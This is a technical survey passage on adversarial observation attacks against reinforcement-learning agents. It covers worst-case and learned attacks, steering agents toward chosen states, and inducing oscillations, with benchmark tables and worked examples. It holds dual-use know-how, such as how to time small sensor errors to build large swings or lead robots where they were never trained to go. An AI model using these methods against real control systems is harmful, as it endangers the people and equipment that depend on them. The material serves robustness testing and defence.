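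With g = −r, value iteration on the attack MDP gives the negative of the agent's value under the strongest attack. Zhang and colleagues (2020) show that a single attack policy achieves this worst case in every state, so the adversary never has to weaken its attack from one starting state to strengthen it from another.

The worst-case return is the lowest that any attack within the budget can cause, so an attack found by training can only give a return at or above it. If an agent earns 1,000 points under such an attack, its worst-case return is 1,000 or less, apart from sampling error.

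The problem is harder for the agent. Zhang and colleagues prove that an agent choosing a policy in anticipation of the strongest attack may do better by acting at random than by following any deterministic rule. There may also be no memoryless policy that is best in every state. In their three-state example, the policy that is best without an attack takes one action in the first state and the other action in the remaining two. The adversary shows the agent the second state when it is in the first, and the first state when it is in either of the others, so every action is wrong and the agent earns nothing. A policy that picks actions at random, regardless of the observation, is unaffected by this attack and keeps some reward. The paper also bounds the loss by how sharply the policy changes across the observations that the adversary's budget allows.

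An adversary can make the agent's reward very low even when the agent doesn't use a neural network. In a follow-up paper, Zhang and colleagues (2021) solved a small grid exactly, with a reward of 1 at a target and −1 at traps. The adversary could show the agent any cell adjacent to its true one. Without an attack the agent walked to the target, but under the best attack it kept returning to a trap. They give the agent's reward under this attack as minus infinity, which holds only without discounting. With their discount factor of 0.9, an agent that lost a point at every step forever would have a value of −10.

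The cause of a failure affects how a tester should interpret it. In image-based tasks, a tiny perturbation often works because the network misreads the image, and a better network might not. The grid policy is a table with one entry per cell, so it can't make that kind of error. It is fragile because neighbouring cells require different moves.

### From gradient attacks to learned attacks

Russo and Proutiere's experiments of 2019 were an early test of whether planning pays off in practice. In MountainCar, an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The discrete version, in which the agent picks one of three pushes, costs the agent one point per step until it reaches the top or the episode ends after 200 steps. For one comparison they ran 500 episodes per method with ε = 0.05:

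| Attack | Mean return | Standard deviation | Best episode | Worst episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −103.4 | 9.2 | −82 | −115 |
| Gradient attack | −134.6 | 33.1 | −81 | −200 |
| Learned, random exploration | −163.2 | 35.0 | −81 | −200 |
| Learned, gradient-guided exploration | −173.6 | 30.0 | −85 | −200 |

The second learned attack has access to the agent's policy. During training, it sometimes tries perturbations in the direction a gradient attack would use, and it keeps those that lower the agent's total reward over a whole episode. Russo and Proutiere caution that the improvement depends heavily on the settings.

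The worst episodes under every attack ran to the time limit, so the car never reached the top in those runs. The limit also caps the measured damage. An attack that always kept the car from reaching the top would lower the mean by 96.6 points, and the three attacks achieved 32%, 62% and 73% of that reduction. The best attacked episodes are about as good as the best unattacked ones, so the attacks had almost no effect from some starting positions. A mean of −163.2 therefore averages near-normal runs with complete failures, and individual episodes may be far from it.

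In their main experiment, the learned attack with ε = 0.07 cut the agent's performance by 30% on discrete MountainCar and by 13% on the continuous version, where the agent chooses how hard to push. Both losses are smaller than the 58% loss at ε = 0.05, where the return fell from −103.4 to −163.2, even though the budget is larger. Discounting probably explains most of the difference, since the appendix plots discounted losses. At a discount factor of 0.99, returns of −103.4 and −163.2 correspond to values of about −65 and −81, a loss of about a quarter. Also, Russo and Proutiere trained the attack only for ε = 0.05 and rescaled its perturbations for other budgets, so an attack trained at 0.07 might have done more harm.

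Each adversary in the main experiment trained against one agent, but the published averages also include attacks on other agents trained for the same task. Russo and Proutiere saw no real difference in damage between the agents. The gradient attack had almost no effect on continuous MountainCar or on LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. On LunarLander, the learned attack needed a budget of at least 0.1 to cause a major loss, perhaps because some state components weren't on a common scale.

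After 500 training episodes, an adversary that shifted the ball or one paddle by one pixel per step had driven a Pong agent from the maximum score to close to the lowest possible one. This result isn't directly comparable with those of Huang and colleagues, because their attack changed all four frames at every step instead of one.

**Walking robots.** Later attacks have overtaken these results on harder tasks. In the 2021 paper, Zhang and colleagues trained an adversary with proximal policy optimisation against agents that control four simulated robots. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d and HalfCheetah have two, and Ant has four. All of them earn reward mainly for moving forward. Sun and colleagues then ran PA-AD, their director-actor method, on the same tasks with the same budgets. The table gives the agent's mean return over 50 episodes:

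| Attack | Hopper (ε = 0.075) | Walker2d (ε = 0.05) | HalfCheetah (ε = 0.15) | Ant (ε = 0.15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3167 | 4472 | 7117 | 5687 |
| Random noise | 2101 | 3007 | 5486 | 5261 |
| Q-value gradient | 1464 | 3424 | 5761 | 4934 |
| Largest change in action | 1410 | 2869 | 1836 | 1759 |
| Robust Sarsa | 794 | 1336 | 489 | 268 |
| Learned adversary (2021) | 636 | 1086 | −660 | −872 |
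| PA-AD | 160 | 804 | −356 | −2580 |

The Q-value gradient attack follows Pattanaik and colleagues. On Walker2d and HalfCheetah it did less damage on average than random noise, though the difference was smaller than the spread between episodes. The attack that seeks the largest change in action comes from Zhang and colleagues' 2020 paper and works on the same principle as DAPGD. It was much stronger than noise on HalfCheetah and Ant, but both learned attacks were far stronger in every task. Robust Sarsa, from the same 2020 paper, trains its own Q-function, robust to small perturbations, for the agent's policy and uses it to push the agent towards low-value actions. It comes closest to the learned attacks, but it still assumes that the agent acts normally afterwards.

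Both learned methods would find the best attack if their training succeeded completely, but the table shows that neither found it on every task. PA-AD left the agent with a lower return than the 2021 adversary did on Hopper, Walker2d and Ant, while the 2021 adversary's attack was stronger on HalfCheetah. The figures for Robust Sarsa and the 2021 adversary are the lowest that Zhang and colleagues found over many training settings, so a tester who trains once may get a weaker attack.

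The gap was largest on Ant, whose state has 111 components, compared with 11 to 17 for the other tasks. Sun and colleagues attribute this to PA-AD's smaller search space. An adversary without access to the agent's network still has to use something like the 2021 method.

**Atari games.** With images as input, the difference in search size decides the outcome. Sun and colleagues gave both methods the same number of training steps against agents trained by two standard algorithms. These are some of the mean scores for the agents trained by DQN, over 1,000 episodes:

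| Game | ε | No attack | Best gradient attack | Learned adversary (2021) | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.0002 | 21 | −14 | 20 | −21 |
| Boxing | 0.001 | 96 | 52 | 94 | 19 |
| RoadRunner | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 5,765 | 43,615 | 0 |
| Freeway | 0.0003 | 34 | 12 | 34 | 9 |
| Seaquest | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 2,337 | 8,152 | 2,304 |

The 2021 method barely changed the scores because training couldn't find its best attack, which in principle is as strong as PA-AD's. A crude gradient attack was far more informative in these games. PA-AD reached the lowest possible score in Pong and RoadRunner but hardly improved on the best gradient attack in Seaquest. Unlike Russo and Proutiere's Pong attack, PA-AD doesn't need a hand-made description of the frame. However, its Pong budget of 0.0002 is even smaller than the 0.001 in Huang and colleagues' tests, so it too needs access to the network's unrounded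 input.

A stronger attack can overturn a claim of robustness. Zhang and colleagues also attacked agents trained to resist attacks, using a penalty on sharp changes in behaviour between neighbouring states. On Ant, such an agent earned 4292 without an attack and 2511 against the 2021 adversary, which seems a moderate loss. PA-AD later reduced the return of the same type of agent to −1296 with the same budget. Two weak attacks raised the agent's return, random noise to 4986 and the Q-value gradient attack to 4805, so a tester who used only those two might have concluded that perturbations improve the agent.

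*State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) presents STAR, an attack that takes the direction of each perturbation from a gradient of the agent's network and learns which components of the state to perturb most. Its training objective combines the negated reward with a term meant to spread the agent's visits over more states. Because the direction comes from the current step, STAR can plan only through its choice of components.

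They tested it on two simulated four-legged robots, Aliengo and ANYmal, over 20 episodes each, and logged speed and falls as well as reward:

| Robot (ε) | Condition | Reward per step | Forward speed (m/s) | Falls per 100 control steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliengo (0.025) | No attack | 0.941 | 3.777 | 0.464 |
| Aliengo (0.025) | STAR | 0.622 | 3.268 | 1.420 |
| ANYmal (0.1) | No attack | 1.141 | 3.973 | 0.025 |
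| ANYmal (0.1) | STAR | 0.714 | 3.053 | 0.746 |

STAR reduced Aliengo's reward by 34%, compared with 28% for the best competing attack. For ANYmal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report a drop of 45%, but the values in their table give 37%. They appear to have divided ANYmal's loss by Aliengo's unattacked reward. Using ANYmal's own unattacked reward also lowers the best competing attack's figure from 38% to 31%, so STAR still causes the larger drop.

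The experiment compared STAR with random noise and eight gradient attacks, but not with the 2021 adversary or PA-AD, so it doesn't show that STAR surpasses either one. The paper's theoretical conditions for a successful attack don't show whether it does, because, as printed, they depend on the sum of the differences between two probability distributions over all actions, which is always zero.

### Flaws the adversary inherits from the agent's reward

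In a strong attack that minimises cumulative reward, the adversary exploits the reward function r as thoroughly as it exploits the agent. The effect on the system therefore depends on details of r that made little difference during normal operation.

The cart-pole agent earns 1 per step, so the adversary makes the pole fall to end the episode early. In discrete MountainCar, the agent loses 1 per step, so the adversary keeps the car in the valley to prolong the episode. Subtracting 2 from every cart-pole reward would change the 1 to −1, and the adversary would then do best by keeping the pole up for as long as possible. The agent's behaviour without an attack would stay the same because its weights are fixed. In a task that never ends, such as the five-cell line, adding a constant to every reward changes the value of every attack equally, so the best attack stays the same.

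A penalty per step can make the adversary protect the agent from the failure that a tester wants to study. Suppose an agent in a maze loses 1 point per step until it finds the exit, and falling into a pit also ends the episode, with no extra penalty. With a discount factor of 0.99, an adversary that keeps the agent wandering forever gains 100. If the agent falls into the pit after 10 steps, the adversary gains less than 10. The strongest attack therefore steers the agent around the pit, and a tester could wrongly conclude that the agent avoids pits even under attack. Steering the agent into the pit becomes the better attack only if the penalty for falling in is more than 100, the discounted total of the step penalties that the fall prevents. A time limit lowers that threshold, to about 87 when 200 steps are left.

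The most effective way to reduce the agent's cumulative reward can also depend on the adversary's strength. While every step still earns the agent a positive reward, the adversary gains by ending the episode or stopping the robot, but once it can make each step's reward negative, it gains by keeping the robot moving. On Ant and HalfCheetah, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that the Robust Sarsa attack made the robot stop with a small positive return, less than a tenth of the normal one. Their learned adversary made it run in the opposite direction and collect a large negative return.

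Ant lost 95% of its reward under Robust Sarsa, 115% under the 2021 adversary and 145% under PA-AD. Losses of different sizes can reflect different kinds of failure, such as stopping or running backwards. For a machine in a corridor, stopping may be the safe response to a faulty sensor. Standing still and lying on its back can earn a robot similar rewards, so a tester has to record its position and posture to tell these outcomes apart.

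**Shaping terms.** Designers often add terms to the reward to make learning easier or behaviour neater, a practice known as reward shaping. An adversary with g = −r profits from these terms as much as from the task itself. In the STAR experiments, the agent's reward at each step is

r = 0.3 × min(v, 4) − 0.00004 × Στ²

where v is the forward speed in metres per second and Στ² is the sum of the squared torques at the robot's 12 joints. The published averages make it possible to estimate how much each term contributed to the loss, assuming that the speed rarely exceeded 4 m/s:

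| Robot | Reward lost per step | Lost through lower speed | Lost through higher torque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aliengo | 0.319 | 0.153 (48%) | 0.166 (52%) |
| ANYmal | 0.427 | 0.276 (65%) | 0.151 (35%) |

About half of Aliengo's lost reward was therefore a torque penalty. Its speed fell by only 13%, while its reward fell by 34%. Higher torque may itself matter, for example if it wears out the motors, but the size of the penalty depends on a coefficient that the designers chose. With a coefficient ten times smaller, the same movements would have counted as a much milder attack, and an adversary trained on that reward would have had less reason to raise the torque.

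Taken literally, the logged rate of 0.464 falls per 100 control steps means that the unattacked Aliengo fell about once every 216 steps, or roughly every two seconds. The fall rates are therefore more useful for comparing attacks than for judging how stable the robot normally is. Reward per step also differs from the cumulative reward that the adversary minimises. A robot that runs well for one second and then falls has a high average reward per step, but it loses the reward from the rest of the episode.

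An adversary with g = −r also has no incentive to cause harm that r doesn't measure, unless doing so lowers r. While the pole stays up and the cart stays on the track, the cart-pole agent earns 1 per step whether the cart stands still or races from one end of the track to the other. The adversary gains nothing from the racing itself, so it will cause it only if that helps to end the episode.

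## Steering the agent to target states or behaviours

If the adversary's goal is to move the cart to one end of the track with the pole still up, the tester has to write that target into the adversary's reward. Negating the agent's reward would not steer the cart there, because the agent earns 1 per step wherever the cart is. There are several common ways to specify the target, and they can produce very different attacks on the same system with the same budget.

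### Four rewards for one target

Suppose an agent keeps a number x close to 0. Each action a changes x to x + a, and the agent overcorrects by choosing a = −1.5x̄, where x̄ is the value it observes. Without an attack, x changes sign and halves at every step, so it soon settles at 0. The adversary wants to move x from 0 to 2 and can shift the observation by at most 1 in either direction.

The adversary can move x to 2 in two steps. It first shows the agent 2/3, and the agent moves x to −1. Then it shows −2, and the agent overreacts with a = 3, which takes x to 2. But the adversary can't keep x there, because the agent leaves x unchanged only if it sees 0, which is 2 away from the true value.

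The table gives a best attack for each of four adversary rewards, with a discount factor of 0.9. The target policy π† in the last row regulates x to 2 just as the agent regulates it to 0.

| Goal | Adversary collects | Path of x after 0 | Adversary's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being at the target | 1 if x ≥ 2, otherwise 0 | −1, 2, −1, 2, … | 4.26 |
| Being close to it | −\|x − 2\| | 1.5, 0.75, 1.125, …, settling at 1 | −10.69 |
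| Arriving once | 1 on the first visit only | −1, 2, then anything | 0.81 |
| Following π† | 1 if a = −1.5(x − 2), otherwise 0 | Anything | 0 |

The adversary that receives a reward of 1 at the target brings x back to 2 every other step, which is as often as it can. The adversary rewarded for keeping x close to the target never brings it to 2, because letting x settle at 1 gives an average distance of 1, while swinging between −1 and 2 gives 1.5. A tester who saw only the second attack could wrongly conclude that x cannot reach 2.

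With the arrival bonus, the adversary's value is the average of γ^τ, where τ is the number of steps until the first visit. The adversary may therefore prefer a faster attack that is less likely to succeed. At γ = 0.9, a certain arrival after 10 steps is worth 0.35, while a 50% chance of arriving after 3 steps is worth 0.36, so the adversary would choose the attack that succeeds half the time over the one that always succeeds. A tester who wants to report a success rate should give the adversary a discount factor at or near 1, even if the agent's is different.

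The agent would have to observe x − 2 to follow π† exactly, which is a shift of twice the budget. The adversary therefore scores 0 in every state, even though it can bring x to the target in other ways.

### Sparse feedback and distance terms

With a reward of 1 at the target and 0 elsewhere, a learning adversary gets no feedback until it first reaches the target by chance. If that takes 20 correct choices in a row between two observations, random choices succeed about once in a million episodes. Testers are therefore tempted to add a distance term, so that the adversary gets feedback at every step:

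g = 1{x ≥ 2} − w |x − 2|

The notation 1{…} means 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and w is a weight that can change which attack is best. Without discounting, swinging x between −1 and 2 earns 0.5 − 1.5w per step on average, while holding it at 1 earns −w, so swinging is better only if w is below 1. With a larger weight, even a perfectly trained adversary stays near the target without reaching it.

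A different distance term avoids this. Let d(s) be the distance from state s to the target. If the adversary also collects w[d(s) − γd(s′)] when the system moves from s to s′, the extra rewards over a whole run add up to

w[d(s₀) − γd(s₁)] + γw[d(s₁) − γd(s₂)] + … = w d(s₀)

All the later terms cancel, so the added reward has the same total for every attack from the same starting state. The best attack therefore stays the same, but the adversary still gets feedback at each step on whether it is approaching the target. This technique is called potential-based shaping. If a time limit ends the episode after T steps, a leftover term −γ^T w d(s_T) favours attacks that end near the target. Setting d to 0 at the time limit removes this term. If the tester omits the factor γ, or rewards steps towards the target without penalising steps away, the adversary can gain reward by moving the system back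 and forth.

### Reaching a state and staying there

The adversary can push x almost as far as 3 in either direction by making the overcorrecting agent swing, but it can hold x only at values between −1 and 1. If a test report states only that the adversary "reached" a state, readers can't tell whether the system stayed there. The length of the stay matters when a room is too hot, but a collision takes only one visit.

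*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) concerns attacks on training, but its target behaviours would also suit an observation attack. In MountainCar, the car has to climb the hill on the left instead of the one on the right, and the attack succeeds once it gets there. A pendulum has to stay at 90° to the right, which takes force at every step. If the target set specified only the angle, the adversary would also receive its reward whenever the pendulum swung through 90° at full speed. Adding a limit on the angular velocity rules this out.

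A target can also be impossible for reasons unrelated to the attack. With the default settings of Gymnasium's pendulum, holding the rod horizontal takes a torque of 5, but the motor's limit is 2. A tester would have to change the settings before using this target.

Control engineers usually express a wish to stay near a state as a quadratic cost. Chen, Kar and Moura (2016), in *Cyber Physical Attacks with Control Objectives*, study an attacker who minimises

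E Σ (xₜ − x\*)ᵀ Q (xₜ − x\*), summed over the steps of the attack

where x\* is the target state and the matrix Q sets how much a deviation in each component matters. A second term in their cost is for avoiding detection. Because the sum runs over every step, the attacker pays for arriving late and for drifting away again. The system is linear: its next state is a fixed linear function of its current state and inputs, plus noise. Chen and colleagues solve the problem backwards from the last step and find that the best attack is a linear function of the target and the attacker's estimates of the system's state. The attacker can work out the coefficients in advance, with none of the trial and error that a neural-network agent requires.

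They also show that moving the target further out in the same direction never makes it easier to reach. Their attacker has no hard budget, so a greater distance makes the target harder to reach but not impossible. With a fixed ε, however, the range of states that the adversary can hold may end abruptly, as it does at 1 in the example.

In a helicopter simulation, Chen and colleagues gave the attacker target values for two velocities, and Q weighted these at least 30 times as heavily as the other eight state components. The attacker brought both velocities to their targets while the helicopter's own controller worked against it. But this attacker altered some actuators as well as some sensors. An adversary that can alter only observations has to work entirely through the agent's reactions, so it may be unable to reach the same targets.

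### Rewarding a target policy

Some goals are hard to express as a set of states. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* gives another example, in which a simulated two-legged robot has to run backwards with high stability. Writing such a policy by hand is difficult, so the researchers trained an agent with a different reward but the same states, actions and dynamics, and used the resulting policy as the target, π†. An observation adversary can then receive a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action matches π†(s). If the agent's policy is stochastic, the expected reward for showing it s̄ is π(π†(s) | s̄), the probability that the agent picks the target action.

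This reward gives feedback at every step, but it counts every match equally, including those that would happen without an attack. Suppose π† agrees with the agent's policy everywhere except at one junction in a maze, where π† turns left and the agent turns right. An agent that passes the junction once in 100 steps already matches π† 99% of the time. If the adversary can't make it turn left, its best attack is to keep the agent away from the junction, which raises the match rate to 100% even though the agent never makes the left turn that the tester cares about. A report that uses the match rate therefore also needs the rate without an attack and a direct measure of the outcome.

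Continuous actions almost never match exactly, so the tester has to use a tolerance or the distance between the two actions. In the example with x, an adversary that minimises the distance between the agent's action and π†'s always shows the agent x − 1, the largest allowed shift, and x settles at 1.

*SEBA* (2025), a black-box attack on agents that take images as input, uses a looser criterion. The agent's action has several components between −1 and 1, and the attack succeeds at a step if one chosen component falls within a chosen interval. SEBA succeeded substantially more often than projected gradient descent. The criterion covers only single actions, so a tester can't infer from the result where the system ends up. The success rate also depends on the interval's width. If the chosen component's values are spread evenly over the range, an interval of width 0.5 contains a quarter of them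 without any attack.

### Luring Atari agents to a chosen frame

Besides their attack that perturbs only selected time steps, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, introduced an early attack with a target state. They call it the enchanting attack. Its target is a game frame that the adversary wants to see after H steps, and it works as follows:

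1. A video-prediction model predicts the frame that would follow a given sequence of actions.
2. A planner samples 2,000 sequences of H actions, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the target, and uses them to sample better sequences over several rounds.
3. The adversary perturbs the current frame to make the agent take the first action of the best sequence.
4. When the next frame arrives, the adversary plans again from there.

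The planner assumes that the adversary can make the agent take any action, so it may choose a route that depends on an action the adversary cannot induce. An adversary that solved the attack MDP would avoid such a route from the start. Replanning at every step corrects some of these failures.

Lin and colleagues tested the attack on five Atari games, against agents trained by two standard algorithms. The perturbation changed no pixel by more than about 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, just under two brightness levels in an 8-bit image. To avoid picking targets by hand, they saved the game at one of ten points in an episode, played H random actions, recorded the resulting frame as the target, and restored the saved game. They tried nine values of H between 1 and 120. An attempt succeeded if the final frame was within a normalised distance of 1 from the target.

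For H below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong and Q\*bert. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand. Lin and colleagues explain that these games have several randomly moving enemies, which made the video predictions less accurate. Another possible reason is that the target is a whole frame, including the enemies' positions, and the agent's actions have limited influence on those positions.

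The 70% figure is hard to interpret because the tolerance is unclear. Lin and colleagues normalised the distance by the image resolution. On the 0-to-1 brightness scale of the agent's input, two frames of 84 by 84 pixels are at most 84 apart before normalisation, so every pair would fall within the tolerance. The reported failures imply that they used a different scale. They also give no success rate for an agent that is not attacked. This baseline matters most for small H, since a Pong frame changes little in a single step, whatever the agent does.

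The random targets also limit the result. Some sequence of actions leads to each of them, but random play seldom leads far from where it started or to any particular danger. The success rate for such targets is therefore weak evidence of how often an attack would reach a target that a tester chose because it would do harm.

### Imposing a new reward in Pong

In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz (2018) gave their adversary its own reward instead of a target frame. They point out that a reward is more flexible and can encode a target state as a special case. Their agents played Pong to win, but the adversary earned a point whenever the ball hit the middle 20% of the opponent's line, even if the opponent returned it.

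The adversary was a neural network that took in the last four frames and produced a perturbation to add to them. Tretschk and colleagues joined this network to the agent's and trained the combined network on the new reward, keeping the agent's weights fixed. They limited the perturbation's ℓ₂ norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes. In the main experiment the limit was about 2.8, enough to turn about eight of the 28,224 input pixels from black to white. The perturbations were visible, but Tretschk and colleagues judged that they wouldn't hinder a human player.

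Tretschk and colleagues attacked eight agents, three downloaded and five of their own, and trained a separate adversary for each. In 40,000 frames, the unattacked agents scored around 100 points on the new reward because some of their shots went through the middle. Under attack, they scored far higher, matching five agents trained from scratch for the new reward. Training those five agents also confirmed that the goal was achievable in the game, which is worth checking before any targeted test.

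Because the unattacked score was already 100, the adversary received points from its first games onwards and never had to learn from sparse feedback. The same method might fail with a target that the agent never reaches by itself.

Tretschk and colleagues also compared their attack with one that follows a target policy. It used the five specially trained agents as π† and applied the fast gradient sign method at each step to make the attacked agent copy their actions. The results depended on the agent under attack:

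| Agents under attack | Training frames | Steps on which the agent took the intended action | Score on the new reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tretschk and colleagues' own | 80 million | 86% to 95% | About equal to the trained adversary |
| Downloaded | 200 million | 49% to 61% | Well below the trained adversary |

They suspect that the longer training and a different schedule of random exploration made the downloaded agents more resistant to the gradient method. Copying π† also has a more general weakness. The policy was trained as though every action would be carried out, so it may rely on actions that the attack often fails to induce. The trained adversary learns from what the agent does, and can search for a route using actions it can reliably induce. The experiment can't separate the effect of this advantage from that of the one-step gradient's weakness, because the two attacks differ in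 both respects.

A larger perturbation budget didn't always help the attacker. The score on the new reward rose as the budget increased from zero to a tenth of its value in the main experiment, but above the main experiment's value, scores varied more from agent to agent. A larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack can't get worse. Tretschk and colleagues conjecture that training became unstable and failed to converge.

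### Targets from preferences and demonstrations

A tester may recognise an unwanted behaviour on sight but be unable to write it as a formula. *RAT* (2025) addresses this case. It argues that the agent's reward is usually too generic to capture complex safety requirements, so an attack that only lowers the reward may miss the behaviour that matters.

RAT builds on preference-based reinforcement learning, in which people watch pairs of short clips and pick the one closer to what they want. A model r̂ then learns to give higher rewards to the clips they prefer. The usual assumption is that

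P(clip 1 preferred) = e^(G₁) / (e^(G₁) + e^(G₂))

where G₁ and G₂ are the sums of r̂ over the two clips. If the sums differ by 2, a person should choose the higher-scoring clip about 88% of the time. In RAT, an "intention policy" learns from these preferences and serves as the target policy. The adversary learns to make the agent follow it, while a weighting function adjusts how much different states count in training. All three components train at the same time. Earlier behaviour-targeted attacks needed a finished π† before they could begin.

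The learned reward r̂ is only an estimate, so the adversary can exploit its errors, much as an adversary with g = −r exploits shaping terms. Evaluations should therefore judge success by human assessment of the final behaviour or by a separate measurement, not by the score under r̂. A fair comparison also needs at least one other attack with the same target. Outperforming an attack designed to minimise reward is weak evidence of success at producing the preferred behaviour, because that attack was not designed to produce it.

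An adversary can specify the target behaviour with demonstrations instead of preferences. *Behavior-Targeted Attack on Reinforcement Learning with Limited Access to Victim's Policy* (Yamabe, Fukuchi and colleagues, 2024) uses imitation learning, which trains a policy to reproduce recorded examples. The adversary learns perturbations that make the agent behave like the examples. It doesn't need white-box access to the agent's policy, and the method isn't limited to one kind of environment.

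Yamabe et al. add a defence in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Behavior Manipulation*, a later version of the same work. They prove that its performance depends on how sharply the agent's policy changes with the state, particularly early in an episode, since an early deviation affects every state that follows. Their training method penalises this sensitivity most at the start of the episode and less later. They describe it as, to their knowledge, the first defence specifically for behaviour-targeted attacks.

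### Which targets are out of reach

An observation adversary can only bring about actions that the agent would take somewhere nearby. In state s, these are

A(s) = { a : π(a | s̄) > 0 for some s̄ within ε of s }

If every route to the target requires at least one action outside this set, no amount of training will produce a successful attack. In the example, the adversary could reach the target of 2 only because the agent overreacts. Had the agent corrected exactly, with a = −x̄, the adversary could never have moved x beyond 1. Feasibility therefore depends on the agent as well as on the system and the budget, so a tester has to check it again for each new agent.

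In a small system, the tester can work backwards to check whether the adversary can reach the target states. The tester starts with the set of target states, adds every state from which some allowed observation can lead into the set, and repeats this until the set stops growing. If the starting state is still outside the set, the target is unreachable. To find where the adversary can hold the system, the tester starts again with all the target states and repeatedly removes those from which no allowed observation is certain to keep the system inside the set. The adversary can keep the system within the remaining states indefinitely.

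Many stochastic policies give every action at least a tiny probability, so A(s) contains every action and almost any target is formally reachable. The highest probability of reaching the target is then more useful to know, and value iteration computes it when the adversary's only reward is an undiscounted one-time bonus for arrival. For a large neural network, the tester usually can't list the actions in A(s), so a failed attack may only mean that the search was poor. Proving that a target is unreachable requires guaranteed bounds on the network's outputs under any attack within the budget.

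*Query-based Targeted Action-Space Adversarial Policies on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2020) found that agents that often act at the limits of their range were naturally more robust to an adversary steering them towards its own goal. That adversary altered the agents' actions, not their observations. Something similar could hold for observation attacks if the agent chooses the same extreme action for every perturbation within the adversary's budget. But if a perturbation within that budget can switch the agent between full left and full right, the adversary can induce either extreme. The researchers acknowledge that frequent extreme actions may not be an ideal source of robustness, and name smoother control as a goal for future work.

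A targeted attack can fail even when its target is reachable. In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) attacked agents that generate movements from camera images, in three simulated tasks and one with a physical robot. They first tried to match a target policy with a fixed perturbation meant to make the robot act as though its goal had moved. This failed in all 40 trials on each of the four tasks. When human operators instead watched the robot and switched between prepared perturbations as it moved, they reached their targets in all 40 trials on each task.

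Yin and colleagues give two reasons for the failure of the matching attack. First, its target policy was the agent's own response to a moved goal, but in the task where they checked this, the agent had learned to go to one fixed place and couldn't reach a moved goal even without an attack. Second, a fixed perturbation can't correct for drift, so small errors built up over time. Neither reason counts against target-policy rewards in general, because in the attack MDP the adversary chooses each observation based on the current true state, as the human operators did, and a tester can check that π† reaches the target before using it.

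The operators' success depended on favourable conditions. They were researchers, and the attack required white-box access to prepare the perturbations and direct access to the image stream. It also allowed much larger changes to the image than Lin and colleagues' attack. In addition, 40 successes out of 40 are still compatible with a failure rate of several per cent. Even so, the robots went to places they had never learned to reach. If perturbations within the budget can make an agent move in each direction, an attacker can lead it along a route that its own goals would never produce. A tester therefore can't rule out a target just because the agent never goes there by itself.

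## Inducing oscillations

In the example with the overcorrecting agent, the adversary made x swing between −1 and 2 only because this was the best way to reach its target. When the swing itself is the goal, the tester first has to decide what should swing, because "oscillation" covers three different things:

- The control signal switches rapidly, while the system may hardly move.
- The system's output, such as a position or a voltage, swings back and forth with a steady amplitude.
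- Each swing is larger than the last, until the system breaks or reaches some limit.

An attack that is very good at causing one of these may not cause the others at all.

### How small errors build up a large swing

Suppose an agent holds a unit mass at position x = 0 by applying the force

u = −(x + δ) − 0.1v

Here v is the velocity and δ is the error that the adversary adds to the observed position, at most 0.05 in either direction. The first term pulls the mass back to the centre like a spring, and the second opposes its motion (damping). Without an attack, any swing slowly dies out, and each cycle takes about 6.3 time units.

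If the adversary holds δ at 0.05, the agent brings the mass to rest at −0.05, where the observed position is 0. The only effect of a constant error is therefore to shift the resting point by the size of the error.

The adversary can do far more by switching the sign of δ whenever the mass changes direction. While the mass moves right, the adversary shows the agent a position 0.05 too far to the left, so the agent pushes the mass further right than it should. While the mass moves left, the adversary does the opposite. The error then always adds a force in the direction of motion, like someone pushing a swing at the right moment.

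Comparing the energy gained and lost in one cycle gives the size of the resulting swing. Let A be the amplitude, ε the budget, k the strength of the spring term (here 1), d the damping coefficient (here 0.1) and ω the frequency in radians per time unit (here 1). The extra force is kε, and the mass travels a distance of 4A per cycle, so the adversary adds energy of 4kεA. If the motion follows a sine curve, damping removes πdωA². The gain grows with A and the loss with A², so small swings grow and very large ones shrink. They balance at

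A = 4kε / (πdω) = 4 × 0.05 / (π × 0.1) ≈ 0.64

This is almost 13 times the shift that a constant error of the same size causes. Random errors shift the mass much less than either. If the adversary draws a new error between −0.05 and 0.05 a hundred times per time unit, the mass typically stays within 0.01 of the centre. A robustness test with random noise can therefore miss this weakness.

The formula is an approximation, because the extra force jumps at each turning point and the motion isn't an exact sine curve. For this system, the amplitude can also be calculated exactly. During each half cycle, the mass swings around a resting point 0.05 from the centre, and damping reduces its distance from that point to 85.4% of what it was at the start of the half cycle. The amplitude therefore satisfies A = 0.05 + 0.854 × (A + 0.05), which again gives about 0.64. Starting from rest, no other attack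 within the budget can push the mass further. The approximation is worse when damping is strong. With d = 1, it gives 0.064, while the exact amplitude is 0.069.

The amplitude is inversely proportional to the damping d, so an agent with half the damping swings twice as far. Damping also determines how long the swing takes to build up. With d = 0.1, the mass needs nearly ten cycles to come within 5% of its final amplitude. In an episode of 20 time units, about three cycles, the swing would reach only about 0.4.

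With d = 2, no attack within the budget can move the mass more than 0.05 from the centre. A constant error then moves it as far as the best-timed switching does.

**Delay.** If the agent receives its measurements late, it pulls too weakly while the mass moves outwards and too strongly while the mass moves back in. Both errors add energy. A short delay τ has roughly the same effect as reducing d by kτ. A delay of 0.05 halves the damping and doubles the swing to about 1.3. A delay of about 0.1 removes all the damping, and with a longer delay the swing keeps growing even without an adversary.

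A longer interval between the agent's actions also reduces its damping. An agent that measures once every 0.1 time units and holds its force constant in between loses half its damping, as it would with a delay of 0.05. At an interval of 0.2 it has no damping left. A tester whose simulated agent acts more often than the real controller will therefore underestimate how far an adversary can make it swing.

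The adversary adds less energy to the motion if it switches δ late. If it is a twelfth of a cycle late, it adds about 13% less. If it is a quarter of a cycle late, it adds none, and if it is half a cycle late, it damps the motion.

### A reward for each kind of oscillation

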